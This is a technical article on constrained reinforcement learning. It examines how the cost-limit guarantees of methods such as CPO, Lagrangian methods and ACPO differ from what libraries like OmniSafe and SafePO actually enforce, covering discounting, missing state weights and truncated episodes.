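# Gaps between the safety guarantees of constrained reinforcement learning and what the code enforces

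## What a safety guarantee in constrained reinforcement learning states

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost below a set limit. Most of the motivating cases are physical. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory. The arm can damage itself, damage the plant around it or hurt someone while it is still learning. Researchers therefore prove theorems about how far the cost can rise above the limit, and programmers write libraries that let other people run the algorithms. Whether a theorem holds for a library's code depends on what exactly the theorem states and on what each step between the proof and the running code replaces.

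### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the task ends or a time limit stops it. Training alternates between collecting episodes with the current policy and adjusting that policy (in practice, the weights of a neural network) so that rewarding actions become more likely.

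Theorists usually add up rewards with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, which shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The agent then maximizes

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. The value V(s) of a state is the same expected sum for an agent that starts in s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent starts in s, takes action a and follows its policy from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state.

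A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second signal, the cost cₜ, and a cost limit d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Each quantity above has a twin for cost, so there is a cost value, a cost advantage and an expected discounted cost Jᶜ(π). With a single cost, the problem that Achiam and colleagues pose is

maximize J(π), subject to Jᶜ(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

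and a policy that meets the condition is feasible. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

None of this specifies what the cost measures. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, provides the most widely used answer. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards and fragile objects. By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 at all others. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe behavior at 2.5% of steps on average. However, they constrain the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode. The environments supply only the cost of each step. In their view, it is up to the algorithm and its human designer to choose what to sum or average and what limit to set.

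A limit of 25 is not a complete safety specification unless the quantity it applies to is also given. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a discounted sum, an average per step and a probability as forms of the constraint. If the cost of a step is at most 1, every policy satisfies a limit of 25 on the average cost per step.

### Which limits imply which

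Let C be the episode cost, the undiscounted sum of the costs in one episode. Four kinds of guarantee recur in the literature. The table lists each one for Safety Gym episodes of 1,000 steps, where each step has a cost of 0 or 1, along with the worst behavior it still permits.

| Kind of guarantee | Formula | Behavior that still complies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | One episode in 40 is unsafe at every step, and the other 39 are clean |
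| Probability of exceeding a limit | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.01 | One episode in 100 is unsafe at every step, and the rest cost exactly 25 |
| Limit on every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Every episode has 25 unsafe steps |
| Limit at every step | P(cₜ ≤ w for all t) = 1 | With w = 0, no unsafe step ever occurs |

A limit on every episode implies both guarantees above it in the table. If C never exceeds 25, its average is at most 25 and the probability of exceeding 25 is zero.

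A limit of 25 on expected cost and a 1% limit on the chance of exceeding 25 do not imply each other. If the expected cost is 25, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ k) ≤ 25/k, so at most a quarter of episodes can reach a cost of 100. For k just above 25, the bound is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing. Conversely, if 99% of episodes have a cost of 25 and 1% have a cost of 1,000, the chance limit is met, but the expected cost is 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 34.75. A designer who wants both guarantees can limit the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk. If that average is at most 25, the overall average is too, and no more than 1% of episodes can exceed 25.

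The limit at every step is the strongest of the four only when it is tight enough. A per-step limit of w caps the cost of a T-step episode at T × w. With graded costs and w = 0.1, an agent could comply at each of 1,000 steps and still accumulate a cost of 100.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) examines seven formulations and proves how they relate. Two of its results are useful for reading code. The first is that, when costs are never negative, a limit d on the whole episode is equivalent to requiring each step's cost to fit within the part of d that the agent has not yet used. A check at every step can therefore enforce an episode guarantee. The second is that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore keeps at least 95% of episodes free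 of unsafe steps. At the benchmark's limit of 25, the same inequality only shows that the probability is at most 25, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

Most of the field still works with expected cost, for practical reasons. The constraint has the same mathematical form as the reward objective, so the same estimators serve for both, and stricter constraints usually lower the reward. The objection is that the average hides how the cost arises. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, point out that it treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure of consecutive unsafe steps to compensate. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real requirements concern single steps. For example, a robot holding a glass may release it only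 over a stable surface, however low its average cost is.

Guarantees also differ in when the limit holds. Some cover only the policy that training eventually reaches, while others cover every policy during training. This difference matters much more for an agent that learns in the real world than for one that learns in a simulator, where unsafe actions hurt nobody.

### Lagrangian methods and trust-region methods

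Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective. They look for a policy that maximizes, and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes,

J(π) − λ (Jᶜ(π) − d)

where λ acts as a price on cost, which the algorithm raises while the cost is above the limit and lowers while it is below. The best-known versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, attach this price to two standard algorithms for unconstrained learning. The approach is simple and fits almost any learning algorithm. Its guarantee comes late: the limit holds once policy and multiplier have converged, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) calls the lack of any guarantee for the policies produced during training a major drawback. Overshoot is on the list of known problems in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial page of one of the libraries.

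Trust-region methods limit how far each update can move the policy. Over a short distance, data from the old policy suffice to predict the cost of the new one, and this prediction is the surrogate. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, picks the update with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. For such an update Achiam and colleagues prove that

Jᶜ(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

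Here πₖ₊₁ is the new policy, and δ is the largest permitted distance from the old one, measured as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The theorem covers every update during training, which is more than a Lagrangian method offers, but it allows the cost to exceed d by a bounded amount.

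The second term, which is the excess the theorem allows, comes to about 1,400 × ε when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the default values in the CPO code of FSRL, another of the libraries. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy. With d = 25, the theorem's bound is above 100 once ε passes 0.054, so it rules out nothing. Because ε is a maximum over all states, a single badly handled state is enough to make it that large. Real updates may stay far below this worst case, but at ordinary settings the proved inequality is a weak reason to expect a cost near 25.

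On the simpler of their own tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO followed the limit almost exactly, while a Lagrangian-type method overshot and undershot it. Ray and colleagues later got the opposite result on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym. They measured each algorithm's excess over the limit as a fraction of an unconstrained learner's excess. CPO, which has the stronger theorem, averaged 0.59, compared with 0.03 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.02 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks, but they had also left out a safety margin that the original experiments mostly used.

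### From the theorem to the logged number

Four open-source libraries account for much of the code that people run. OpenAI released safety-starter-agents with Safety Gym in 2019. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody has maintained safety-starter-agents since, and introduces a replacement, also called OmniSafe, which is a large framework from Peking University. The same research group released SafePO, a collection of 16 algorithms, with *Safety Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym. The fourth library is FSRL. The limit of 25 spread because Safety Gym and its successor are the common benchmark.

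Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms these libraries contain and which have proven safety guarantees. For the expected-cost problem, the table includes eleven algorithms that learn by interacting with an environment and that at least one of the four libraries implements. It lists no safety guarantee for nine of them, and a guarantee only after convergence for the other two. CPO is among the nine despite its theorem, presumably because the theorem describes an update that no program computes exactly.

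CPO in OmniSafe illustrates the stages a guarantee goes through from theorem to code. The theorem concerns an exact solution, exact expectations and the discounted cost. In the practical algorithm from the same paper, Achiam and colleagues replace the exact problem with a linear and quadratic approximation, estimate its terms from sampled episodes, and check the proposed step against those estimates. To add a safety margin, which Ray and colleagues left out, they constrain the sum of the real cost and a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

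The third stage is library code. The theory requires the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, Jᶜ(πₖ) − d. A single line in the source code of OmniSafe (2023) computes this by subtracting the setting "cost_limit" from the entry "Metrics/EpCost" in the program's training log. That entry is an average of episode cost, which the code uses in place of the theorem's discounted expectation.

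Someone then has to choose the cost limit. OmniSafe's tutorial *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes cost_limit as "Constraint for agent to avoid too much cost", but doesn't specify whether the cost is discounted or over what period it accumulates. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* sets the limit to 25 and compares it with an episode cost, while the configuration on the same page gives a discount factor of 0.99. In FSRL, the default limit for a CPO policy is infinity, so a caller who builds the policy directly and omits the argument gets no constraint.

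In the last stage, a user checks safety by plotting the logged episode cost against the limit. OmniSafe's CPO update takes its constraint from the same log entry, so a curve below the limit of 25 confirms that the program met its own constraint. The curve is not evidence that this constraint is the one in the theorem.

### Assumptions, approximations, bugs and silent gaps

A mismatch between the theorem and the program is often something other than a bug and needs a different remedy, though people tend to call it a bug.

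An assumption is a condition that the paper states and the theorem needs. CPO's bound assumes that the new policy solves the constrained update exactly. The proofs of Wachi and colleagues assume that costs are never negative. If a user's task has negative costs, the theorem is still true and the code may be correct, but the theorem doesn't apply to that task. The user can find this out by reading the paper.

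An approximation is a known departure that the paper discloses, such as the linearized update in CPO. Achiam and colleagues explain why they need this update and add the inflated cost to offset its error. Ray and colleagues omit that margin but report doing so, so their omission is also an approximation. Such choices may seem unwise, but they don't mislead readers.

An ordinary bug is a place where a program or its documentation differs from what its author intended. OmniSafe's tutorial contains several. The paper proves an upper bound on the change in cost, but the tutorial prints a lower bound. The tutorial also attaches the theorem on constraint violation to an update equation with no cost constraint, for which the theorem is false. Its sample of the step check allows a distance of 1.5 times the target, while the current source code allows only the target distance. These errors do not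 affect the running program, but an auditor who used the tutorial as the specification would be checking the code against the wrong statements.

A silent gap occurs when the running code enforces a property different from the stated guarantee without raising an error or warning. OmniSafe's CPO prints a red alert when the current policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step is likely to bring it back. The limit does not hold at that moment, but the failure is not silent because the alert appears in the log. The gap is silent for the inflated cost, which the tutorial presents as part of CPO. The CPO class in the source code contains no such term and constrains the ordinary cost, yet the program runs normally and its curves look like CPO curves.

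The usual quality checks would not catch the missing inflated cost either. Ji and colleagues support OmniSafe's reliability with unit tests and results consistent with the original papers. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO nearly satisfied its constraint even without the inflated cost, so on their tasks a version without it could be mistaken for a faithful reproduction.

A silent gap can come from a bug, such as a wrong sign that loosens the constraint without stopping the program, but it can also occur in code that works as intended. The line that reads the episode cost from the log probably does what its programmer wanted, and it follows the benchmark's definition of the constraint but departs from the theorem. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on which statement the user relies on, so an auditor has to identify that statement first.

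A gap can also make the code stricter than the guarantee requires. When costs are never negative, the plain sum over an episode is at least as large as the discounted sum over the same steps, so a program that keeps the plain sum to 25 or less does the same for the discounted sum. If the guarantee limits the plain sum but the program limits only the discounted sum, the plain sum could reach many times the limit without any sign of this in the program's output.

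## Discounted cost and episode cost

With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the same behavior can have an episode cost of 25 and a discounted cost of 2.5. Much of the theory limits the discounted cost. The libraries mostly compare the limit with the episode cost but use a discount when they train the network that predicts future costs, so one program uses both measures with a single limit, d.

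### What a limit of 25 allows

Suppose an agent incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step, or 25 per episode. Its discounted cost is

0.025 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹⁹) = 0.025 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − γ) ≈ 2.5

because the weights add up to almost exactly 100. To reach a discounted cost of 25, the agent would have to incur 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. A program that applied the benchmark's limit of 25 to discounted cost would accept an agent that is unsafe a quarter of the time.

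Discounted cost depends on when costs occur as well as on their total. A total cost of 25 has a discounted value of about 22.2 if it is incurred in the first 25 steps, but only about 0.001 if it is incurred in the last 25. An agent could incur no cost for 138 steps, then a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 862, and still have a discounted cost just below 25.

Some tasks justify a discount. The discounted cost equals the expected undiscounted total cost of a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. It therefore suits a robot that may be switched off at any moment, which happens after 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. It is much less suitable for a robot that runs for the full 1,000 steps. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) object in *ACPO* that discounting steers algorithms toward policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

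### Both measures in one program

The network that predicts future costs is the cost critic, an estimate of the cost value Vᶜ(s). The data buffer of OmniSafe (2022) prepares its training data. For each step of a stretch of experience, the buffer computes

cₜ + γVᶜ(sₜ₊₁) − Vᶜ(sₜ)

which is the amount by which the cost turned out higher than the critic predicted. The cost advantage is a sum of these errors over the following steps, in which an error k steps ahead has the weight (γ × lam_c)ᵏ. With the default estimator, the critic's training target is this advantage plus the old prediction. The discount γ therefore enters both the advantage and the target. The buffer accepts separate values of the decay setting for reward and cost (lam and lam_c) but only one gamma, so a user cannot remove the discount from the cost without also removing it from the reward.

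The Lagrange multiplier λ depends on the average undiscounted episode cost. OmniSafe (2023) computes the multiplier's loss as −λ × (mean_ep_cost − cost_limit). SafePO subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. The cost advantage uses discounted costs, so the multiplier and the advantage it scales are based on different measures of cost.

If a Lagrangian method with this mixture settles with λ above zero, the average episode cost must still equal the limit, because otherwise λ would keep changing. But the discount affects which actions training discourages. For example, an agent might have to choose between incurring a cost of 1 now and a cost of 2 in 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the later cost has a discounted value of only 0.73, so training favors it, although it doubles the episode cost. A higher λ strengthens that preference. In a task full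 of such choices, λ could keep rising while the episode cost stayed above the limit.

CPO combines the two measures in one inequality. To the logged excess in episode cost, OmniSafe's code adds a predicted change that it derives from discounted advantages. If the agent is 10 over the limit, a steady improvement that removes the excess lowers the discounted cost by only 1. On the theorem's scale, the inequality would therefore demand ten times too much. (The code also lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which changes the scale again.)

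Papers also switch from discounted cost in their theory to episode cost in their experiments. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) presents a Lagrangian method that corrects violations more strongly where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. Its theory limits the discounted cost to d, but its experiments compare the average episode cost with d = 25 and treat any run above it as a violation. On PointGoal, a navigation task, the method averages 23.7 and CPO averages 26.9.

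CPO fails by that standard, but it meets the constraint in the theory. If no step costs more than 1 and γ is 0.99, an episode cost of 26.9 corresponds to a discounted cost below 24, even if every unsafe step comes at the start. If the cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted cost is about 2.7. Measuring episode cost instead of discounted cost therefore does not make the trained policies less safe than the theory requires, but it weakens the link between the experiments and the claim of optimality. Belouadah and colleagues prove that their modified problem has the same candidate solutions as the original constrained problem, but the original limits the discounted cost. Its best policy could usually incur far more cost, and earn more reward, than any policy that passes the test in the experiments.

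### Converting one limit into the other

The usual conversion from a limit d on episode cost to a limit on discounted cost is

d × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of steps in an episode. The formula divides d evenly among the T steps and adds up the discounted shares. It is exact if the expected cost is the same at every step. The table applies it to d = 25 and T = 1,000. Its last two columns give the number of unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1, that fit within the converted limit if they all come at the start or all at the end of an episode.

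| γ | Converted limit | Steady episode cost allowed by an unconverted limit of 25 | Unsafe steps at the start | Unsafe steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 | 2 | 633 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 39.5 | 15 | 42 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At γ = 0.99, the conversion corrects the tenfold error for steady costs but does little to protect against costs that come late. A conversion that works for any timing has to use the smallest weight in the episode, γᵀ⁻¹, which reduces the limit from 25 to about 0.001. A single unsafe step would exceed that limit unless it came in the last 321 steps, so this version is useless in practice.

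Raising γ to 0.999 brings the two measures much closer together but weakens the theorem, because the worst-case bound for CPO contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01, as before, the permitted excess over the limit grows from about 1,400 × ε to about 141,000 × ε. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, a tutorial on another algorithm, gives the same bound for that method.

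The conversion also depends on an assumed episode length. If an episode ends after 200 steps with a total cost of 25 spread evenly across them, its discounted cost is 10.8. This is more than four times the limit of 2.5 obtained by assuming T = 1,000, even though the episode's undiscounted cost is exactly 25.

Programs need the conversion when they compare the limit with a discounted quantity. A method that collects fresh episodes for each update can read the episode cost directly from them. Saute RL works differently. It gives the agent an extra observation, the share of a safety budget that remains, and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the budget runs out. In its Saute adapter, OmniSafe (2023) applies the formula above to the setting safety_budget, with a discount factor of its own called saute_gamma. The remaining share z starts at 1, and after each step the code computes

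z ← (z − cₜ / converted budget) / γ

Repeated substitution shows that z stays positive exactly as long as the discounted cost so far is below the converted budget. With a budget of 25 and saute_gamma at 0.99, three unsafe steps at the start of an episode trigger the penalty, but an agent that stays safe until step 367 can be unsafe at every later step without triggering it. Setting saute_gamma to 1, as a user might do to limit episode cost exactly, makes the formula divide by zero, and the program stops with an error. OmniSafe uses the same conversion in its adapter for Simmer, a method from the same researchers as Saute RL.

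*CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the code for a Lagrangian method that learns largely from stored experience, also makes this conversion, but only for Safety Gym tasks, where it handles a discount factor of 1 separately. Its multiplier depends on the difference between the limit and the cost critic's prediction, so the limit has to be in discounted units. For all other tasks, including the simulated walking robots in its instructions, the code compares the unconverted limit with the prediction of the same kind of critic.

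If the critic's discount factor is below 1, the setting cost_lim therefore has two meanings in the same program. A user who intends it as an episode limit gets a much looser constraint on a walking task than on a navigation task. The program prints the number it will use under the label "Constraint Budget", so an attentive user could notice the discrepancy.

The choice of measure is harder to check in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The program cannot run a new policy to measure its episode cost, so it may have to rely on a critic's estimate. Definitions also differ: *Online Optimization for Offline Safe* (2025) defines the cost of a recorded episode as a discounted sum, while other work on the problem uses the plain sum. A threshold copied from one setting to the other can be ten times too strict or too loose.

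### The missing weight on later states

The discount has a second role, which most code leaves out. To lower the discounted cost, a program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the cost fastest, and then moves the other way. The gradient is the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ Aᶜ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. One discount is inside the cost advantage Aᶜ and shrinks the later consequences of an action. The other is the factor γᵗ, which shrinks the influence of actions taken late in the episode. Theorems usually express this factor through the discounted state distribution, which Agnihotri and colleagues describe as the discounted fraction of time that a policy spends in each state.

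OmniSafe's buffer returns observations, actions, advantages and training targets, but not the weight γᵗ or a time index the learner could use to compute it. An average over these data therefore gives the last step of an episode the same weight as the first.

Leaving the factor out lets the program learn from the whole episode. With the factor and γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps and 99% on the first 460. If the steps were independent, 1,000 weighted steps would carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. The program would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode, and the agent would have little incentive to behave safely there.

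The next table compares how much a cost of 1 influences the action that caused it, assuming an accurate critic and γ = 0.99.

| Action and its cost | Gradient of discounted cost | Usual code | Gradient of episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action at step 0, cost at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action at step 0, cost 500 steps later | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Action at step 900, cost at once | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

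When costs follow quickly from actions, as when a robot drives into a hazard, the usual code comes close to the gradient of the episode cost, so dropping the weight partly corrects the mismatch with the benchmark. It doesn't help when costs come much later, as when a robot turns into a corridor that leads to a hazard hundreds of steps later, because the critic's discount still shrinks those costs to almost nothing.

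The resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective, as a two-step example shows. An agent enters a room with probability p(x), and its expected cost inside is v(y), where x and y are separate policy parameters. The discounted cost is γp(x)v(y), and its gradient has components γp′(x)v(y) and γp(x)v′(y). Without the state weight, the first component stays the same and the second becomes p(x)v′(y). If these formed the gradient of some function, the derivative of the first with respect to y would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x. These derivatives are γp′(x)v′(y) and p′(x)v′(y), which differ whenever γ is below 1 and both slopes are nonzero. A proof that gradient descent on the discounted cost converges therefore does not cover this update, even with perfect estimates.

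### Algorithms built for the cost that users measure

An alternative is to prove the theorem for the quantity that the user intends to measure. ACPO does this for tasks that run indefinitely. Agnihotri and colleagues limit the long-run average cost per step,

lim (1/N) E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N₋₁ ] as N → ∞

A limit of 0.025 on the average cost per step corresponds to a total cost of 25 per 1,000 steps. A plain sum of future costs would grow without end, but subtracting the long-run average from each step's cost before adding keeps the difference between two actions finite without a discount. ACPO chooses its updates as CPO does, but its predictions weight states by how often the current policy visits them in the long run, so steps collected after the process has settled should be weighted equally.

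If the current policy is within its limit l, the theorem for an exact ACPO update guarantees that

average cost of the new policy ≤ l + √(2δ) σε

where δ and ε have the same meaning as in CPO's bound, except that the cost advantage is now undiscounted. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the bound becomes looser. The factor σ takes the place of γ/(1 − γ)² in CPO's bound and grows when the process is slow to forget its starting state. The theorem therefore still applies to undiscounted costs, for which CPO's bound becomes infinite.

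The theorem also assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other. Many robot tasks violate this assumption, so the theorem does not cover a robot that can fall and never get up. Calculating σ requires the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. As with CPO, the practical algorithm only approximates the exact update.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. In Point-Gather, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's, and it violated the constraint no more than CPO did. In Ant-Gather, its reward was 41.1% higher, and it satisfied the constraint. On Grid and Bottleneck, the two tasks with the most complex observations, ACPO violated the constraint more often but still did better than the other algorithms.

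These gains are hard to attribute to the change of criterion alone. CPO was trained on a discounted objective with γ = 0.999 but scored on averages over 1,000 steps, which put it at a disadvantage. The disadvantage should be moderate, though, since the last step still has 37% of the weight of the first. ACPO also estimates advantages differently, and its recovery step after a violation takes reward into account, whereas CPO's uses only cost. Either difference could account for part of the improvement.

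A long-run average still isn't an episode cost. An agent could incur a cost of 100 in its first 1,000 steps and almost none afterward, and its long-run average would be near zero. If the task restarts every 1,000 steps, the agent goes through the expensive phase each time. Fixed-length episodes need a theory of their own, in which the change in episode cost from policy π to policy π′ is

Σₜ E[ Aᶜₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with states and actions from π′

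Here Aᶜₜ is the undiscounted cost advantage under π with T − t steps left. It depends on t because a risky position matters less with 10 steps left than with 900. A critic whose only input is the robot's surroundings cannot represent this difference, so it needs the time step as an input too.

e-COP optimizes policies for this fixed-length problem. Unlike CPO and ACPO, it does not need to invert a large matrix for each update, so it requires less computation for large networks. In tests on Safety Gym tasks, it was the best or close to the best of the algorithms compared. Other algorithms matched or beat it on some tasks, so optimizing for the fixed-length problem does not guarantee a better policy. Any advantage from removing the discount should be clearest when costs arrive long after the actions that cause them.

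## Unfinished episodes, time limits and resets

An episode's total cost is known only once the episode ends, but many training programs collect a fixed number of steps and stop even if an episode is unfinished. The data from an episode can therefore end in three ways. The task may end, for example because a robot falls over. A time limit may stop the episode, usually after 1,000 steps in the benchmark tasks, or the round of data collection may end partway through the episode. In each case, the program needs a future cost for the critic to assume after the last recorded step and a rule for whether to include the episode's total in the average it compares with the cost limit.

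### Filling in the missing future

After a step with cost c that leads to state s′, the simplest training target for the cost critic is

c + γVᶜ(s′) if the episode could continue, or c alone if it could not

Bootstrapping means using the critic's estimate, Vᶜ(s′), in place of costs the program has not observed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains when to do this for rewards, and the same reasoning applies to costs. Termination is treated as entering a state that the agent can never leave and where every step has zero cost, so the target is c alone.

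At a time limit, the right target depends on the task. If the limit exists only to vary the training data and the robot will later run indefinitely, costs after the limit still count and the program should bootstrap. If the task itself ends after 1,000 steps, no later cost counts and the target is c. The agent then needs the remaining time as an input, as in any fixed-length problem. When a round of data collection ends in the middle of an episode, the program should bootstrap for either kind of task, because the task could have continued.

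Treating an interruption as a termination makes the critic underestimate future costs. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 0.025 per step indefinitely, so its true cost value at γ = 0.99 is 2.5. The last step before the interruption gets a target of only 0.025. A critic that cannot observe the time receives conflicting targets for similar states and learns roughly their average, as Pardo and colleagues found for rewards. If it learned from the discounted sum of costs up to each interruption, that average would be about 2.0 with interruptions every 500 steps and about 0.9 with interruptions every 100.

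The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real termination, which adds a cost that can never occur. The size of this cost is unpredictable because no recorded step starts from a terminal state, so the critic never trains on one.

Pardo and colleagues tested both kinds of task with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent trained on 200-step episodes, with bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps. Another agent, which observed the remaining time in 300-step episodes, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen had the simulation continued. A safety limit on a 1,000-step episode permits the same kind of behavior, because an agent that observes the time has no reason to avoid a crash at step 1,001.

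### How OmniSafe handles each ending

The on-policy adapter of OmniSafe (2023) runs the current policy and fills the data buffer for algorithms such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. At the start of each round, it resets every environment and sets the running totals of reward, cost and length to zero. After each step, it adds the new cost to the total and checks whether the data from that environment end at that step.

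| How the data end | Future cost given to the buffer | Episode cost logged? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | Yes |
| Time limit | Critic's estimate for the episode's last observation | Yes |
| End of the round, episode still running | Critic's estimate for the current observation | No |

The middle row requires some care because OmniSafe's AutoReset wrapper restarts a finished environment within the same step, so the observation it returns already belongs to the next episode. OmniSafe keeps the finished episode's last observation under the name "final_observation", and the adapter correctly reads it from there. Gymnasium, the standard interface for such environments, changed this convention in version 1.0. Its wrapper now resets one step later, returns a reward of zero for that step and no longer supplies "final_observation". Code that looks up the missing entry stops with an error, while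 code that stores every step would record a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next.

OmniSafe's time-limit wrapper replaces any truncation signal from the environment inside it with its own step-count check, whereas Gymnasium's wrapper preserves the inner signal. If the inner environment has the shorter limit, OmniSafe's wrapper discards its signal, and later code treats the episode as still running.

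The adapter handles future costs as if the task had no time limit, although the benchmark's cost limit of 25 applies to episodes of 1,000 steps. The critic's estimate therefore includes costs beyond the point where the logged cost stops. This mismatch is fairly harmless because it encourages the agent to keep avoiding costs near the end of an episode. Setting future costs to zero at the time limit would fit the benchmark better only if the agent could also observe the remaining time.

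A programmer writing a new adapter can easily make a worse mistake by omitting the future cost when calling the function that closes a stretch of data in the OmniSafe buffer. This argument is optional and defaults to zero, so omitting it treats every ending as a termination, and the program runs without an error or warning.

### Costs that never reach the limit

The missing log entry in the table's last row matters more than the critic's target, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both take the episode cost from the log. Costs in an unfinished episode still train the critic and affect the cost advantage, but they do not change the Lagrange multiplier λ or CPO's measure of how far the policy is over the limit. The next round starts with a reset, so the interrupted episode never finishes.

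If a user collects 20,000 steps per round across 40 environments, OmniSafe gives each environment 500 steps. On a task with 1,000-step episodes, no episode then completes unless it terminates early. OmniSafe checks that the steps divide evenly among the environments, but not that each share is long enough for an episode. It calculates the average cost in the log by dividing the sum of the stored costs by their number. When no costs are stored, this is 0/0, which gives NaN ("not a number").

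OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian checks the average before updating the multiplier and stops the run with an error if it is NaN. This check is in the algorithm's code, and the logger has none. Because every ordering comparison with NaN is false, an algorithm without the check could keep running with a meaningless constraint.

The same settings can fail silently if some episodes finished earlier in training. OmniSafe keeps its store of episode costs between rounds and averages over the last 50 completed episodes, however old they are. For example, a walking robot may at first fall within 500 steps, and these short episodes fill the store with low costs. As the robot learns to stay upright, fewer episodes finish, and once none do, the average stays at its last value whatever the robot does. If that value is below 25, every update pushes λ down toward zero. The NaN check passes because the average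 is a valid number. Tianshou, a general reinforcement learning library, handles this case more clearly because its summary of returns can be None if no episode ends during collection.

The logged mean cost can also be wrong when many episodes finish. Suppose each environment runs for 900 steps, and half of all episodes end at step 100 with a cost of 1, while the other half would run for 1,000 steps with a cost of 50. The true mean is 25.5, slightly over the limit of 25. But the long episodes can't finish within 900 steps, so the log includes only the short ones and the logged mean is 1. PPO-Lagrangian would lower λ as if the policy were 24 under the limit.

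Most of the data in this example come from episodes that the log omits. On average, each environment completes about one short episode per round and spends the other 800 steps in a long one. If the long episodes incur cost at a constant rate, an environment accumulates a cost of about 41 per round, but the log includes only 1 of that.

Longer rounds reduce the error slowly. The next table gives the expected results for the same mixture of episodes, averaged over all completed episodes in many environments.

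| Steps per environment in each round | Logged mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.0 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 17.3 | 25.5 |
| 2,000 | 19.9 | 25.5 |
| 20,000 | 24.9 | 25.5 |

Even in the last row, the policy appears to meet the limit of 25 but actually violates it. The log contains too many short episodes because they can finish almost anywhere in a round, while a long episode must start at least 1,000 steps before the end. This bias lowers the logged cost when long episodes have higher costs than short ones, and raises it when they have lower costs.

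OmniSafe prints a warning when the end of a round interrupts an episode. The stable version reports the number of steps at which this happened, and the newer version reports the number of environments. Neither message mentions that a cost is missing from the constraint. Both versions also print the warning when an episode reaches its time limit on the last step of the round, even though no cost is missing then. A user with 1,000-step episodes and 1,000 steps per environment in each round would see it every round and could reasonably learn to ignore it.

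The "Value/cost" entry in the same log is a partial check, because it averages the critic's predictions over all steps, including those in unfinished episodes. It is in discounted units, so it cannot be compared directly with the limit, but if it rises while the logged episode cost stays flat, that is a reason to look further.

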